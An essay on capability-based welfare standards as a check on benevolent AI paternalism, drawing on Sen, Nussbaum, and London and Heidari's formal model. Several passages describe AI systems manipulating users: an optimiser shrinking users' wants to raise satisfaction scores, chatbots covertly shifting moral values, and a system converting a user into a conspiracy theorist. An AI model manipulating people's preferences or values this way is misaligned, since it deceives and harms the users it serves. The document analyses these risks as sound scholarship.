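# Capability-based welfare standards as a guard against benevolent AI paternalism

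## The pampered-pet worry and three standards of welfare

A capability-based welfare standard judges how well a person's life is going by what they can really do and be. It comes from the capability approach, which the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen introduced in 1979 and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum later developed into a theory of justice. The approach is best known from international development, where the United Nations Development Programme uses it as an alternative to income per head. It also bears on an old worry that a powerful AI built to look after people might leave them safe and contented but unable to run their own lives.

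People who discuss that worry usually talk about pets. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a Life magazine article about a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute, quoted the MIT computer scientist Marvin Minsky on what would follow if computers got control of an economy or a defence system. Minsky said that people might never get control back and would survive only as long as the machines allowed it: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." The wording may be inaccurate, since Minsky later said that the article had misquoted him on another point, a forecast of human-level AI within three to eight years.

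Forty-five years later Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, welcomed the same prospect. According to Fortune (2015), he told a technology conference that the thought of machines in charge had scared him at first but now comforted him. He expected them to treat people much as people treat dogs, hundreds of years in the future. ITPro's *Steve Wozniak says humans will become robot pets* quotes him more fully as saying that humans want to be "the family pet and be taken care of all the time". Wozniak had already begun feeding his own dog filet steak and chicken every night, to treat it as he would want to be treated. TIME's *Apple’s Co-founder* adds that he was optimistic because he thought very intelligent machines would see the need to preserve nature, including humans.

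Minsky saw being kept as a pet as a lucky escape, while Wozniak saw it as a happy ending. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) quotes both remarks and uses an analogy to explain why it matters who is right. People board planes despite the risk of a fatal crash because the best case is a safe arrival. If the best case were a hijacking that everyone survived after a few traumatic days, people would refuse to board whatever the odds. So if being a pet is the best that people can hope for from a superintelligent AI, they need to know whether it is any good. Luck thinks it might not be so bad. The paper is a reply to the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who thinks that even a friendly superintelligence would dominate people, because it could interfere in their lives and they would have no control over that power.

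Wozniak's dog gets steak, a warm house and a vet, and as far as anyone can tell it is content. But it has no say in when it goes out, where it lives or whether it has puppies. It cannot leave, and it would be in trouble if its owner stopped coming home. Hardly anyone objects to owners deciding these things for the dog's own good, because a dog, unlike an adult human, has no considered view of its own interests to override. Paternalism is interfering with a person's choices for that person's good, on the assumption that one's own judgement is better. Luck quotes the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who stresses that the paternalist imposes a reading of your interests and discounts your own as inferior.

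The pampered-pet worry is slightly broader than paternalism in this strict sense. A user can end up in the dog's position even if the machine never blocks a choice, because it handles everything before the user has thought of choosing.

### Three things a benevolent AI could aim at

Suppose engineers build an AI that is benevolent in the thin sense that its only objective is people's good. They still have to specify what that good consists of. They could choose satisfaction, meaning that people feel pleasure or get what they prefer; comfort, meaning that people have resources and security, such as food, housing, money, medical care, and protection from harm; or capability.

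Sen developed the capability standard from objections to standards much like the other two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) traces these objections to his 1979 lecture "Equality of What?", which compares two people with identical resources, one of them disabled. The disabled person can do less with the same money and also has to spend much of it on a wheelchair. A count of resources misses both losses. Measuring satisfaction instead does not reliably fix this, because the disabled person may have a sunny temperament and draw great pleasure from very little, while the other is hard to please. Equalizing their satisfaction would then mean moving resources away from the person with the greater need.

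Sen built a small vocabulary for such cases. A functioning is something a person does or is, such as being nourished, reading or taking part in local politics. A capability is the real opportunity to achieve a functioning, whether or not the person takes it. A conversion factor is a feature of the person or the surroundings that determines how far the person can turn a resource into a functioning. *Sen's Capability Approach*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates these terms with a bicycle. A bicycle gives most people transport, but how much depends on the rider's health, the state of the roads and social norms. Someone without legs gets no transport from it, even if they find the bicycle delightful.

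The word "real" matters in the definition of capability because a legal right can be impossible or dangerous to use. A citizen with the right to vote lacks the capability to vote if the nearest polling station is 200 kilometres away and they have no car, or if they live next door to one but risk a beating for going in. A citizen who could easily vote but stays at home has the capability without the functioning.

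A person's capability set consists of all the combinations of functionings the person could achieve, from which the person chooses one. A commuter who takes the bus but could have walked or cycled has all three options in the capability set, but only the bus ride among that day's functionings.

Sen's best-known illustration of why unused options count is the contrast between fasting and starving. Two people who have eaten nothing for a week may be in exactly the same physical state, so a record of their achieved functionings would show no difference between them. But one of them could eat and has chosen not to, perhaps for religious or political reasons, while the other has no food. For Sen, this is a difference in how well their lives are going, and an evaluation has to account for it.

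The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the capability approach still treats feeling happy as a valuable functioning in its own right, one among many. Which others belong with it is disputed. Nussbaum has drawn up a list, while Sen prefers to leave the question to public reasoning. Sen objects to using satisfaction as the only measure of welfare, mainly because people can adapt to deprivation and come to feel satisfied with it. This problem becomes more troubling when a machine is doing the measuring.

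### Wants that shrink to fit

People adjust what they want to what they have been able to get, so they want little when little was possible. Philosophers call the result an adaptive preference. Sen's examples are the beggar, the landless labourer, the domestic servant who works round the clock and the housewife reconciled to her subjection. Their feelings about their lives involve what Sen calls "compromises with a harsh reality", and they may cheerfully say they are satisfied. People who are plainly ill may sincerely say that their health is fine.

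For a development economist, this is mostly a measurement problem, because a survey of satisfaction will understate deprivation. An AI that maximises satisfaction could also exploit it. Suppose satisfaction is the share of a person's wants that are met. Someone who wants ten things and has seven of them scores 7/10. The AI could raise the score to 10/10 by supplying the missing three, or to 7/7 by getting the person to stop wanting them. Both are perfect scores, so the measure does not distinguish between the two methods. If the missing three are a garden, a trip abroad and a reconciliation with a brother, the second method may well be easier.

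Some human helpers also change what a person wants instead of improving the person's situation, but their reach is limited. A system that talks with someone every day, selects much of what they see and learns from each reaction has far more scope to do this. The stronger the optimiser, the more ways it has to do it. The system needs no plan to manipulate anyone. If engineers train it on reported satisfaction, training reinforces whatever behaviour raises the reports, including lowering people's expectations. In Sen's cases, people's wants shrank mostly as a by-product of poverty or subjection, whereas here shrinking them would be a way to meet the training target.

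One natural fix is to have the AI aim for informed preferences, the ones a person would have after learning more and thinking harder. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a partial solution. It works when a person has changed their mind through learning, because the later preference is better informed. But when preferences have drifted, or have adapted to an oppressive or addictive environment, neither the old preference nor the new one is better informed, so this approach gives no guidance.

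A designer also can't simply forbid an AI to change what people want, because people change their own wants deliberately, for instance by practising an art in order to appreciate it better, and a good teacher helps them do so. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that it is not obvious how to separate legitimate changes from illegitimate ones. This difficulty limits the argument from adaptive preferences. The argument gives a strong reason to doubt a high satisfaction score from a system able to influence the score, but it doesn't show that any particular contented person is mistaken.

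A capability standard is less vulnerable to an AI that changes what people want, because talking people out of wanting to travel does not give them a way to travel. I would not call it immune if the value of a capability depends on what people have reason to value, since a persuasive enough machine could influence that too.

### The case against preferences as the target

The trouble with satisfaction matters more because AI developers mostly aim at it, according to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues. They argue that the dominant practice in AI alignment, the project of getting AI systems to act reliably in accordance with human values, is "preferentist", meaning that it treats preferences as the basis of value. They divide this position into four theses and object to each.

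The opening thesis is descriptive. It holds that people act, approximately, so as to maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, and that a single number, utility, can represent how much they prefer each outcome. In machine learning the usual version is the Boltzmann model, in which the probability that a person makes choice *c* is

P(*c*) ∝ exp(β · E[U(*c*)])

Here E[U(*c*)] is the person's expected utility from the choice, and β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. At β = 0 choices are random, and as β grows without limit, the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1. The objection is that human errors are systematic, while the model allows only for random ones, and that people hold some values they cannot compare on a single scale. People also construct their preferences from reasons and values, so preferences are not fundamental.

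The next thesis is that rationality consists in maximising expected utility, and that engineers should design and analyse AI systems accordingly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that a rational agent need not maximise expected utility, and that expected utility theory does not specify which preferences are acceptable. Under the remaining preferentist theses, an AI is aligned with one person when it satisfies that person's preferences, and with many people when it satisfies their preferences in aggregate. But one person's preferences change over time and conflict between contexts, and an aggregate may not track anyone's welfare.

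Their discussion of current training methods bears most directly on the pampered-pet worry. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate a system's outputs, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and the system learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The raters answer narrow questions, such as how well a response follows the instructions. They do not judge whether the response, or a thousand like it over two years, would be good for the user as a whole. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept the method for bounded tasks like buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily weigh cost against quality, but they object to extending it to an assistant that accompanies someone through life.

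The paper proposes that AI systems follow normative standards suited to their social roles rather than preferences, and that the people affected negotiate and agree on those standards. For a general-purpose assistant, the standard would be the ideal of a good assistant. This is not yet a capability standard, although the paper draws on Sen and Nussbaum when it discusses adaptation. The ideal leaves open whether a good assistant cooks dinner or stands by while its user cooks, which is the central question in the pampered-pet worry.

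Later work partly fills this gap. *Beyond Preferences* argued that preferences fail to capture the "thick" content of human values, and *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) takes up the term, proposing "thick models of value" as a basis for aligning AI and institutions together. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, comes closest to a capability standard. Ruan warns that an AI system can become very effective at satisfying wants that it "helps to induce, intensify, or narrow", and so defines a system's value as the difference it makes to people's and communities' durable capabilities to flourish. Gains in one dimension cannot make up for a fall below a critical threshold in another. Ruan deliberately uses no equations and leaves formalisation and empirical calibration for later.

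*Positive Alignment* (2026) raises two awkward questions for anyone who wants AI to serve a person's flourishing and not just the person's stated wishes. When may the AI resist those wishes, and who has the standing to define flourishing: individuals, communities, companies, or democratic institutions? The paper holds that there is no purely technical answer. An AI that overrules people to keep them capable would also be paternalistic.

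### Ana and her two assistants

An invented example shows where the three standards differ. Ana is 74 and can cook, manage her money, travel and see her friends. Her life could continue in two ways, each with a different AI system in her house.

The full-care assistant does everything for her. It plans and makes the meals, pays the bills, books the journeys and arranges the visits, and Ana rates her satisfaction at 9 out of 10. The on-request assistant is equally competent but helps only when she asks. Some days she asks a lot. On others she burns the rice or spends an irritable hour on a bank statement, and she rates her satisfaction at 7. After two years of full care Ana can no longer cook or manage money unaided. With the on-request assistant she can still do all four things. (Whether real users lose skills in this way is a question for experiments; here it is simply part of the story.)

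| Standard | What it looks at | Full-care assistant | On-request assistant | Ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Ana's own rating | 9 out of 10 | 7 out of 10 | Full-care |
| Comfort | Meals, money, safety | Everything in order, no effort | Everything within reach, some effort and a few slips | Full-care, narrowly |
| Capability | What Ana can do after two years | Travel and see friends; no cooking or managing money unaided | All four, alone or with help | On-request |

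On many evenings an observer could not tell Ana's two lives apart, because in both she eats a good dinner that a machine has cooked. With the on-request assistant, she is like the person who fasts, since she could have cooked and chose not to. Under full care she had no such choice. Her kitchen is just as well stocked, but she has lost her cooking skill, the conversion factor that used to turn groceries into dinner.

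Feedback on individual tasks would not have given any warning either. Each meal was good and each bill went out on time, so Ana would have rated them all highly. Her 9 is hard to interpret for the same reason that Sen distrusted the cheerful servant's answer. She would give the same 9 whether she had been glad to be rid of cooking from the first day or had missed it for some months and then stopped wanting what she could no longer do.

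The capability standard seems to favor the on-request assistant because it would do anything for Ana that the full-care assistant does, if she asked, and she could also do it herself. Two things weaken this argument. First, asking takes effort, and a person who is tired, proud or forgetful may not ask. Second, feeling content is itself a functioning, and Ana may be able to reach 9 out of 10 for contentment only under full care. Neither set of options would then contain the other, and somebody would have to weigh two points of contentment against two lost skills. A woman who had disliked cooking for fifty years might reasonably choose the extra contentment.

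## A formal model of capability and benefit

Comparing Ana's two assistants required some guessing about which options she had and which of them mattered. *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) offers a more exact method. Alex John London, a philosopher, and Hoda Heidari, a computer scientist, both at Carnegie Mellon University, wanted precise criteria for when an AI system genuinely assists someone. They extended Sen's notation to people whose lives AI systems affect, whether or not those people use the systems.

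### From resources to a capability set

The model starts with a vector *x* of a person's resources, such as housing, money and books. The set *X* contains every bundle of resources the person could in practice obtain, for instance by spending some of the money. London and Heidari count an AI system as a resource if the person can get hold of it, and they also count information, including knowledge of how to use the system.

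The vector *c* describes the person, from eyesight and strong legs to acquired skills like reading English. The vector *s*, which London and Heidari added to Sen's notation, describes the society: its roads, its libraries, its norms about what to wear to work. Between them *c* and *s* hold the conversion factors. A pattern of use *f* is a way of putting the resources to work, and the result is a functioning vector *b*, a list of what the person does and is:

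*b* = *f*(*x*; *s*, *c*)

Suppose Ana has rice and vegetables in the kitchen (*x*), knows how to cook them (*c*) and lives near a shop that delivers (*s*). If she decides to cook (*f*), one entry in *b* is a home-cooked dinner. She chooses *x* and *f* on the day. She can't change *c* and *s* that quickly, but people change both over months or years, for example by learning a language or pressing for social reform.

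The capability set *Q* collects every functioning vector within the person's reach:

*Q* = { *b* : *b* = *f*(*x*; *s*, *c*) for some *x* in *X* and some available *f* }

This set includes lives that nobody should have to settle for. To screen them out, London and Heidari give each functioning vector a rating *r*(*b*) on every basic capability, taking the capabilities from Nussbaum's list of ten, and compare the ratings with a vector of thresholds θ. The lives that pass make up what they call the person's real freedom:

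*Q*\* = { *b* in *Q* : *r*(*b*) ≥ θ }

The inequality has to hold for each capability separately, so excellent health does not make up for having no friends. London and Heidari justify the thresholds by an interest that everyone shares in being able to form a plan, pursue it and change it. The thresholds therefore don't depend on anyone's idea of a good life.

People don't have to live above the thresholds. Someone who could take time off but finds the job more fulfilling than any hobby may choose to drop below one of them, and on this account society should not interfere. But someone who works the same hours because there is no alternative has been wronged. The two people have different sets of options available to them, as do someone who fasts and someone who starves.

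### What the person values

The function *v* adds the person's own life goals to the model by scoring each functioning vector on them. If someone cared about a career and a family, *v* would return two numbers for every possible life. The scores reflect the person's considered and well-informed view of a good life. London and Heidari use *u* for any other preference that people act on, such as a sudden craving.

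Choosing by *u* does no harm in trivial matters, such as which pencil to use to sign a form. On larger matters, London and Heidari regard choosing by a *u* that conflicts with *v* as a breakdown in the person's agency. One of their examples is someone who knows they will badly want to send certain messages after a few drinks. While sober, they install software that blocks the messages until they can solve some arithmetic. After drinking, they will prefer by *u* to send the messages, even though they prefer by *v* not to.

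Sen's version of *v* produced a single number. London and Heidari return several, because some people hold that the parts of a life cannot be traded off on one scale. As a result, the ranking of lives is only partial. One life beats another if it scores at least as well on every goal and better on at least one. A life scoring (5, 3) beats one scoring (4, 3), but neither (5, 3) nor (3, 5) beats the other. The best achievable lives are the ones that nothing else within reach beats:

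*M* = { *b* in *Q* : no *b*′ in *Q* beats *b* according to *v* }

London and Heidari expect *M* to lie inside *Q*\* for most adults who don't live in poverty or under severe oppression, since people need the basic capabilities to carry out nearly any plan.

### Permissible interactions and grades of benefit

In this model, an interaction is anything another person or an AI system does to change someone's *X*, *c* or *s*. London and Heidari use *Q*′ for the person's capability set after the interaction, and state two conditions that every morally permissible interaction must meet.

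- **Non-emptiness.** If *Q*\* had something in it before, it must still have something in it afterwards.
- **No worsening.** For every life *b* in *M*, there must be some life *b*′ in *Q*′ that scores at least as well as *b* on every one of the person's goals.

The non-emptiness condition is deliberately weak. An interaction may shrink *Q*\* as long as one adequate life remains, because people often give up some options for something they want more. The no-worsening condition protects the options that matter to the person. An interaction must meet both conditions, but it can meet them and still be wrong.

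The model distinguishes weak from meaningful benefit. An interaction is weakly beneficial if it improves *Q* as judged by *u*, and almost any gadget does this for someone. London and Heidari's example is a smart speaker that lets its owner play music without reaching for a phone. In a Carnegie Mellon University article, London asked how many people had bought an Alexa and no longer used it. An interaction is meaningfully beneficial if it improves a person's real freedom, most clearly by lifting them over a threshold, or improves their best achievable lives as judged by *v*. A rescue system that finds earthquake victims under rubble could improve their real freedom. A language model that builds a website for a shopkeeper who can't afford a programmer could improve the shopkeeper's best achievable lives, if the shop is central to their plans.

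The formula for weak benefit contains a slip. It requires that every old option have a new one at least as good, and that some new option beat some old one. Anyone who already has two options of unequal value meets this test even when nothing changes, because each option is as good as itself and the better one beats the worse one. The formula for improving real freedom has the same fault. The one for improving *M* does not, because nothing in *Q* beats anything in *M*. The slip hardly affects Ana, since London and Heidari say that *M* is generally the set to examine once a person is above all the thresholds.

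### Ana's sets

Ana's ability to travel and see her friends is the same under both assistants, so her sets need only cover cooking and money. We call her life "own" if she does both jobs herself, "cook" if she only cooks, "books" if she only handles the money, "served" if a machine does both, and "neglect" if nobody does either. We assume she has two life goals, running her own household, scored by how many of the two jobs she does, and contentment, scored on the same ten-point scale as before. We also assume that before either assistant arrived, she did both jobs herself and rated her contentment at 6.

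| | Before either assistant | After two years on request | After two years of full care |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Q*, with scores for household and contentment | own (2, 6), neglect (0, 2) | own (2, 7), cook (1, 7), books (1, 7), served (0, 7), neglect (0, 2) | served (0, 9), neglect (0, 2) |
| *Q*\* | own | own, cook, books, served | served |
| *M* | own (2, 6) | own (2, 7) | served (0, 9) |
| Non-emptiness | | Met | Met |
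| No worsening | | Met | Violated |
| Benefit | | Meaningful | Weak |

Full care easily meets the non-emptiness condition. Ana is fed, solvent and in company, so "served" meets any ordinary set of thresholds, and one such life is enough to make *Q*\* non-empty. Wozniak's idea of a happy ending would also meet the condition. A designer could prevent this by raising θ until an adequate life required being able to run a household unaided, but then anyone who had always relied on a housekeeper would count as deprived.

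Full care fails the no-worsening condition. Ana's best life used to score (2, 6), and (0, 9) is worse on the first goal, however high her contentment goes. Full care is still weakly beneficial if *u* is simply how pleased she is in the evening. The model therefore separates worsening from weak benefit, which a satisfaction survey does not distinguish, and it rules out full care without anyone having to say how much contentment a lost skill is worth.

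It does so only because this Ana wants to run her own household. For the woman who has disliked cooking for fifty years and doesn't care who pays the bills, *v* might contain contentment alone. Her best score would then rise from 6 to 9, and full care would be permissible and meaningfully beneficial, which seems right for her. The conditions therefore exclude the pet outcome only for people whose considered values oppose it.

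The conditions have a loophole even for the more independent Ana. Suppose the full-care assistant keeps her skills up by making her take a cooking lesson every afternoon and do an hour of accounts every Friday, and that she does well and scores (2, 9). Both conditions hold, even though this is now the only adequate life she can lead and she has no say in it. London and Heidari write that it is a person's prerogative to decide among the lives in *M*, but their formula guarantees only that something equally good remains. They list unjustified paternalism and domination as wrongs in their own right, and expect paternalism over important matters to violate one of the two conditions. The compulsory lessons are a counterexample, unless making her own decisions is one of the goals that *v* scores.

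London and Heidari mean the model as a shared dictionary for ethicists and AI developers, and hope to turn it into teaching material. In a footnote, they warn that readers may be tempted to put it into computer-readable form and automate compliance with its criteria. They say this is not currently its intended use, and they foresee serious ethical and technical difficulties. A design team can discuss with its users what belongs in *v*, but a system that had to satisfy the conditions by itself would need to estimate *v* and θ for each person, and would also be one of the things acting on them.

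### An AI that changes the values

The no-worsening condition judges the lives before and after an interaction by the same *v*. London and Heidari treat *v* as fixed and leave relaxing this assumption to later work. Suppose that two years of full care also changed Ana's mind, so that she sincerely no longer minds who runs the house. Her best life has got worse by her old values, which means the assistant violated the condition, but it has improved from 6 to 9 by her new ones. The model gives no way to choose between these verdicts. Adaptive preferences, usually raised as a problem for satisfaction standards, are therefore a problem for this capability standard too, because they can change the values used to compare lives.

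People's considered values may be no harder for a machine to shift than their everyday wants. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this. In the study, 53 people, mostly in their twenties, rated on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative. They then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to shift their judgement, and four with a chatbot that kept to non-moral topics. Where the first chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later. Where it argued for strictness, the average among 26 participants rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings of the acts discussed with the second chatbot did not change significantly. Participants found the two chatbots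 equally likeable and convincing.

The chatbot pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, but extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people repeat them. The control ratings were a weak check on this because they started near the middle of the scale, where such drift would hardly show. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation. Rating someone else's nepotism is also very different from planning one's own old age. Still, the conversations were brief, while a household assistant would have years to influence someone.

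If a person's values can change, someone has to decide which version of those values to judge outcomes by. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, made this choice explicit by including the person's changing preferences in the mathematical description of an AI's task. In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. The first exposure scores −100 by his original preferences, but it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist. Each later exposure scores +100 by his new preferences. A system that maximizes the total score, judging each exposure by Bob's preferences at the time, will convert him whenever the interaction lasts more than two steps.

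Judging everything by Bob's original preferences would protect him, and London and Heidari's fixed *v* amounts to doing this. But the same rule locks people into the preferences they start with. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when he first uses the system, it will keep feeding him conspiracies indefinitely. Carroll and colleagues also imagine a therapy chatbot that learns its user Charlie's preferences while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and keeps encouraging those patterns after the point where he would have begun to question them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) similarly warns that tying people to their current values may keep them from the transformative experiences through which values often change. It adds that a personal assistant may acquire a hidden incentive to make its user's preferences more predictable, which would make full care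 easier to provide.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which preferences count and found all of them flawed. Some reward influence that people would object to, and the rest are so cautious that in many settings the AI should do nothing. One cautious rule lets the AI act only if the result is at least as good as inaction by every set of preferences the person could come to have. This rule works well for Ana if we consider only her old and new values. It allows the on-request assistant, which takes her from (2, 6) to (2, 7), an improvement by both sets of values, and it rules out full care, which is worse than inaction by her old values. But the rule covers every outlook an AI could bring her to adopt, and one of those might be a dislike of having machines in the house, so on a strict reading it would rule out the on-request assistant too.

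Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI systems will influence what people want and try to limit that influence. They treat preferences as a state that changes over time, in layers from momentary wants up to abstract values, and allow a system to pursue a person's well-being only within five constraints. The layers must not come into lasting conflict. The person must endorse the whole course of events in retrospect. Preferences must not move too far or too fast compared with how they would have developed under some baseline. The system must not make the person's factual beliefs less accurate. When the system is unsure what someone wants, it should keep that person's options open.

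Full care passes the test of endorsement, because the Ana who looks back is the contented one. Whether it passes the limit on influence depends on how far her preferences may move and on the baseline, and Kanwal and Tran leave both open. Two years of full care probably moved her preferences a long way compared with living alone, but perhaps hardly at all compared with having a devoted live-in housekeeper. Kanwal and Tran also concede that a baseline of no intervention is a poor guide where existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. A designer can therefore use their framework to specify which changes in Ana count as legitimate, but somebody still has to decide which ones do.

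### Skills that decay

London and Heidari also limit the model to the time of the interaction. They say the choice of time span matters ethically but leave that question for elsewhere. The table above goes beyond this limit by comparing Ana before with Ana two years later. On the day the full-care assistant arrives, she can cook as well as ever. Her capability set has only gained the option of being served, so neither condition gives a reason to object.

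Checking again at every dinner doesn't solve the problem. Ana loses almost none of her skill by taking one evening off. If the loss is too small to register in *v*, every dinner passes the check, and after 730 dinners she can't cook. If *v* is fine-grained enough to register the loss, the no-worsening condition may rule out every dinner a machine makes for her, which is absurd.

What the model lacks is an account of how *c* changes with use. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, have a simple one. A person has a skill level *k* between 0 and 1 and hands a share *p* of tasks to an AI. Skill grows through practice and fades without it, and Δ measures how strong the fading is. If the person keeps *p* constant, skill eventually settles at

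*k* = (1 − *p*) / (1 − *p* + Δ*p*)

With Δ = 2, the value Huang and Vishnoi use for illustration, Ana's cooking capability settles at 1 if she cooks every dinner and at 0 under full care. If she asks the on-request assistant for one dinner in ten, it settles at 0.82, and if she asks for three in ten, at 0.54. She would keep the right to cook whenever she liked but would gradually get worse at it.

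People don't usually keep *p* constant, either. In the full version of the model, a person delegates more whenever the AI does the job better than they would, and less whenever it does worse. There are then two stable outcomes, full skill with no delegation and no skill with full delegation, and the starting point determines which one the person reaches. Suppose Ana and the machine begin as equally good cooks, each with skill *a*. The tipping point is the share

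*p* = (1 − *a*) / (1 − *a* + Δ*a*)

For two mediocre cooks, with *a* = 0.5, the tipping point is one dinner in three, and for two excellent ones, with *a* = 0.9, it is about one in nineteen. If she starts above that share, she drifts towards losing the skill altogether. More generally, Huang and Vishnoi prove that a better AI never raises the tipping point. They also prove that AI help can improve a person's performance at first but leave it lower in the long run than it would have been without AI, so an early check may wrongly suggest that the help is beneficial.

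Huang and Vishnoi chose these equations partly because they are easy to analyse, and they present the results as qualitative, so 0.54 is not a forecast. The result still weakens the contrast between the two assistants. An assistant that waits to be asked, but is much better than its user at everything, may cause the same loss as full care, though more slowly and with her permission each time.

The obvious repair is to apply the conditions to the capability sets a person will have in future years, as well as today's. This requires forecasting *c* and changing the comparison. Ana is 74 and may lose some of her skill whatever happens, so comparing her skill before and after would count any decline due to age against the assistant. It is fairer to compare her skill with what it would have been without the assistant.

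London and Heidari let the thresholds θ depend on *c*, because some people have disabilities so severe that no help would bring them up to the usual threshold on every capability. If *c* can decline through long reliance on a machine, θ could in principle fall too, and a system could keep someone above the threshold by making them less able. Setting θ according to the abilities people had before the interaction would prevent this.

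### Options that need the machine

The sets also show only that an option is available, not who could take it away. Because an AI system is just another resource in *x*, a dinner that Ana can have only if the assistant cooperates counts in *Q* exactly as much as one she can make herself. London and Heidari do note that once people depend on a system for things central to their lives, its faults become dangerous to them, but their notation does not capture this risk. A rough check is to delete the assistant from *X* and work out the sets again. In the story, after two years of help on request, Ana still has "own" and "neglect", and *Q*\* contains the life she led before. After two years of full care, only "neglect" remains, and *Q*\* is empty.

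## Which capabilities to list, and who decides

The basic capabilities in London and Heidari's model come from Nussbaum's list of ten. Sen has consistently refused to adopt that list or any other for general use. Anyone specifying what an AI should promote runs into the same disagreement, because someone has to decide what the specification includes.

### Nussbaum's ten capabilities

In *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, Nussbaum (2003) starts from human dignity and works out what a life worthy of it requires. The table summarises the ten capabilities she arrives at. The last column applies them to a person whom a machine keeps as Wozniak keeps his dog, with every comfort and plenty of affection but no say in anything.

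| Capability | What it covers | A person kept like a well-kept dog |
|---|---|---|
| Life | Living to the end of a normal lifespan | Met |
| Bodily health | Good health, food and shelter | Met |
| Bodily integrity | Moving about freely, safety from assault, choice in sex and reproduction | Safe, but cannot leave or decide whether to have children |
| Senses, imagination and thought | Education, free expression, works of one's own choice, pleasure | Pleasure only |
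| Emotions | Loving, grieving and feeling justified anger, without constant fear | Met |
| Practical reason | Forming a view of the good and planning one's life critically | Not met |
| Affiliation | Living with and caring about others, with equal standing | Company, but no equal standing |
| Other species | Living with concern for animals, plants and nature | Met |
| Play | Laughing, playing, enjoying recreation | Met |
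| Control over one's environment | Taking part in politics, owning property, seeking work on equal terms | Not met |

This person has five of the ten capabilities, lacks two entirely and has the other three only in part. The things Wozniak looked forward to are in the rows where the pet does well.

For Nussbaum, doing well on those rows does not make up for falling short on the others. Each capability has a threshold, a minimum level to which everyone is entitled, and a society that leaves anyone below a single threshold is not fully just, however rich it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the theory is deliberately partial and leaves open what justice requires once everyone has reached the thresholds. She also leaves each country to specify the entries in more detail.

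In a 1997 passage quoted in Ratti and Graves's *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025), Nussbaum wrote that a society that overrides these liberties gives its members "a merely animal level of satisfaction". She still considers needing care compatible with dignity. She criticises Kant for separating the rational person from the animal, and points out that people begin life helpless and may depend on others for as long as twenty years at the end of it. A machine would therefore not violate the list simply by washing and feeding a frail person. The pet's life is objectionable because the one being cared for has no say in the care.

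This helps explain why two of the entries have a special role. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics*, Nussbaum considers all ten equally important but holds that practical reason and affiliation suffuse the rest. In her view, people live in a fully human way when they shape their lives together with others instead of merely following other people. Her entry on work, for example, requires that a job leave room for the worker's own reasoning and for mutual recognition between colleagues, so well-paid drudgery under orders would not be enough. If the entry on health works the same way, it requires more than having enough to eat.

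It is easier to show from the list what is wrong with the pet's life than what is wrong with full care. After two years Ana can still vote, own her house, travel, see her friends and say what she thinks, and cooking and bookkeeping are not on the list. Whether she has practical reason depends on how it is read. If she only has to be able to reflect on how she wants to live, she has it. If her own planning has to guide everything else she does, she does not have it, because the assistant settles her meals, journeys and visits before she has thought about them. Nussbaum's brief definition fits either reading, so a designer who copied it into a specification would still have to pick one.

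### Why Sen refuses to write a list

Sen objects to fixing a final list of capabilities, rather than to the ten that Nussbaum chose. In *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason* (2004), he points out that people assess capabilities for different purposes, from measuring poverty to judging human rights, and argues that they should select and weigh the capabilities for each context through public discussion. Because people's understanding of capabilities also improves, he writes that it would be a mistake to build "a mausoleum" for a list that is supposed to be fixed and final.

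Sen also thinks the people whom a policy will affect should decide which capabilities it serves. A theorist who decided for them would be paternalistic, even if the list were wise. Robeyns (2017), in *Critiques and Debates*, uses Sen's background to explain this view. Sen made his name in social choice theory, which studies how a group can combine its members' preferences into a decision.

Nussbaum replies that "freedom" gives no guidance until someone says which freedoms matter. A factory's freedom to pollute limits its neighbours' freedom to enjoy clean air. The freedom to ride a motorcycle without a helmet is trivial, and an employer's freedom to discriminate by race is unjust by definition. At a public discussion in 2001, Sen answered that freedom is always good in itself even though people can misuse it, just as male strength is good even though men can use it to beat women. Nussbaum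 finds this absurd when the freedom is a freedom to do injustice.

In one of Nussbaum's examples, motorcyclists might pay a good deal for the right to ride without a helmet, while many citizens would pay little for the right to vote. Of the two, she counts only the right to vote as a basic entitlement. An AI system that inferred a list of capabilities from what people pay for, click on or ask for could easily rank riding without a helmet above voting.

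Robeyns, a philosopher at Utrecht University, thinks part of the quarrel comes from confusing the capability approach, which is a general framework, with particular applications of it. No single list could suit every use of the framework, so she thinks Sen is right not to supply one. But a particular theory or policy must select capabilities. On her reading, Sen accepts this but wants the selection made through a proper procedure. An AI's specification is a particular application, so it must select capabilities too.

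### Robeyns's criteria

Robeyns proposed a procedure in a 2003 article on gender inequality to limit the bias of whoever selects the capabilities. It has five criteria. People drawing up a list should write it out, discuss it and defend it. They should explain and justify the method they used. They should choose a level of abstraction that suits the list's purpose, since a philosopher and a housing office need different lists. If the list is meant for practical use, they should first draw up an ideal version and then a second one that allows for missing data and political limits. The entries should cover everything important, and none should reduce to another. Robeyns used these criteria to draw up a list of fourteen capabilities for comparing women and men in Western societies. Unlike Nussbaum's list, it has separate entries for domestic work and control over one's own time.

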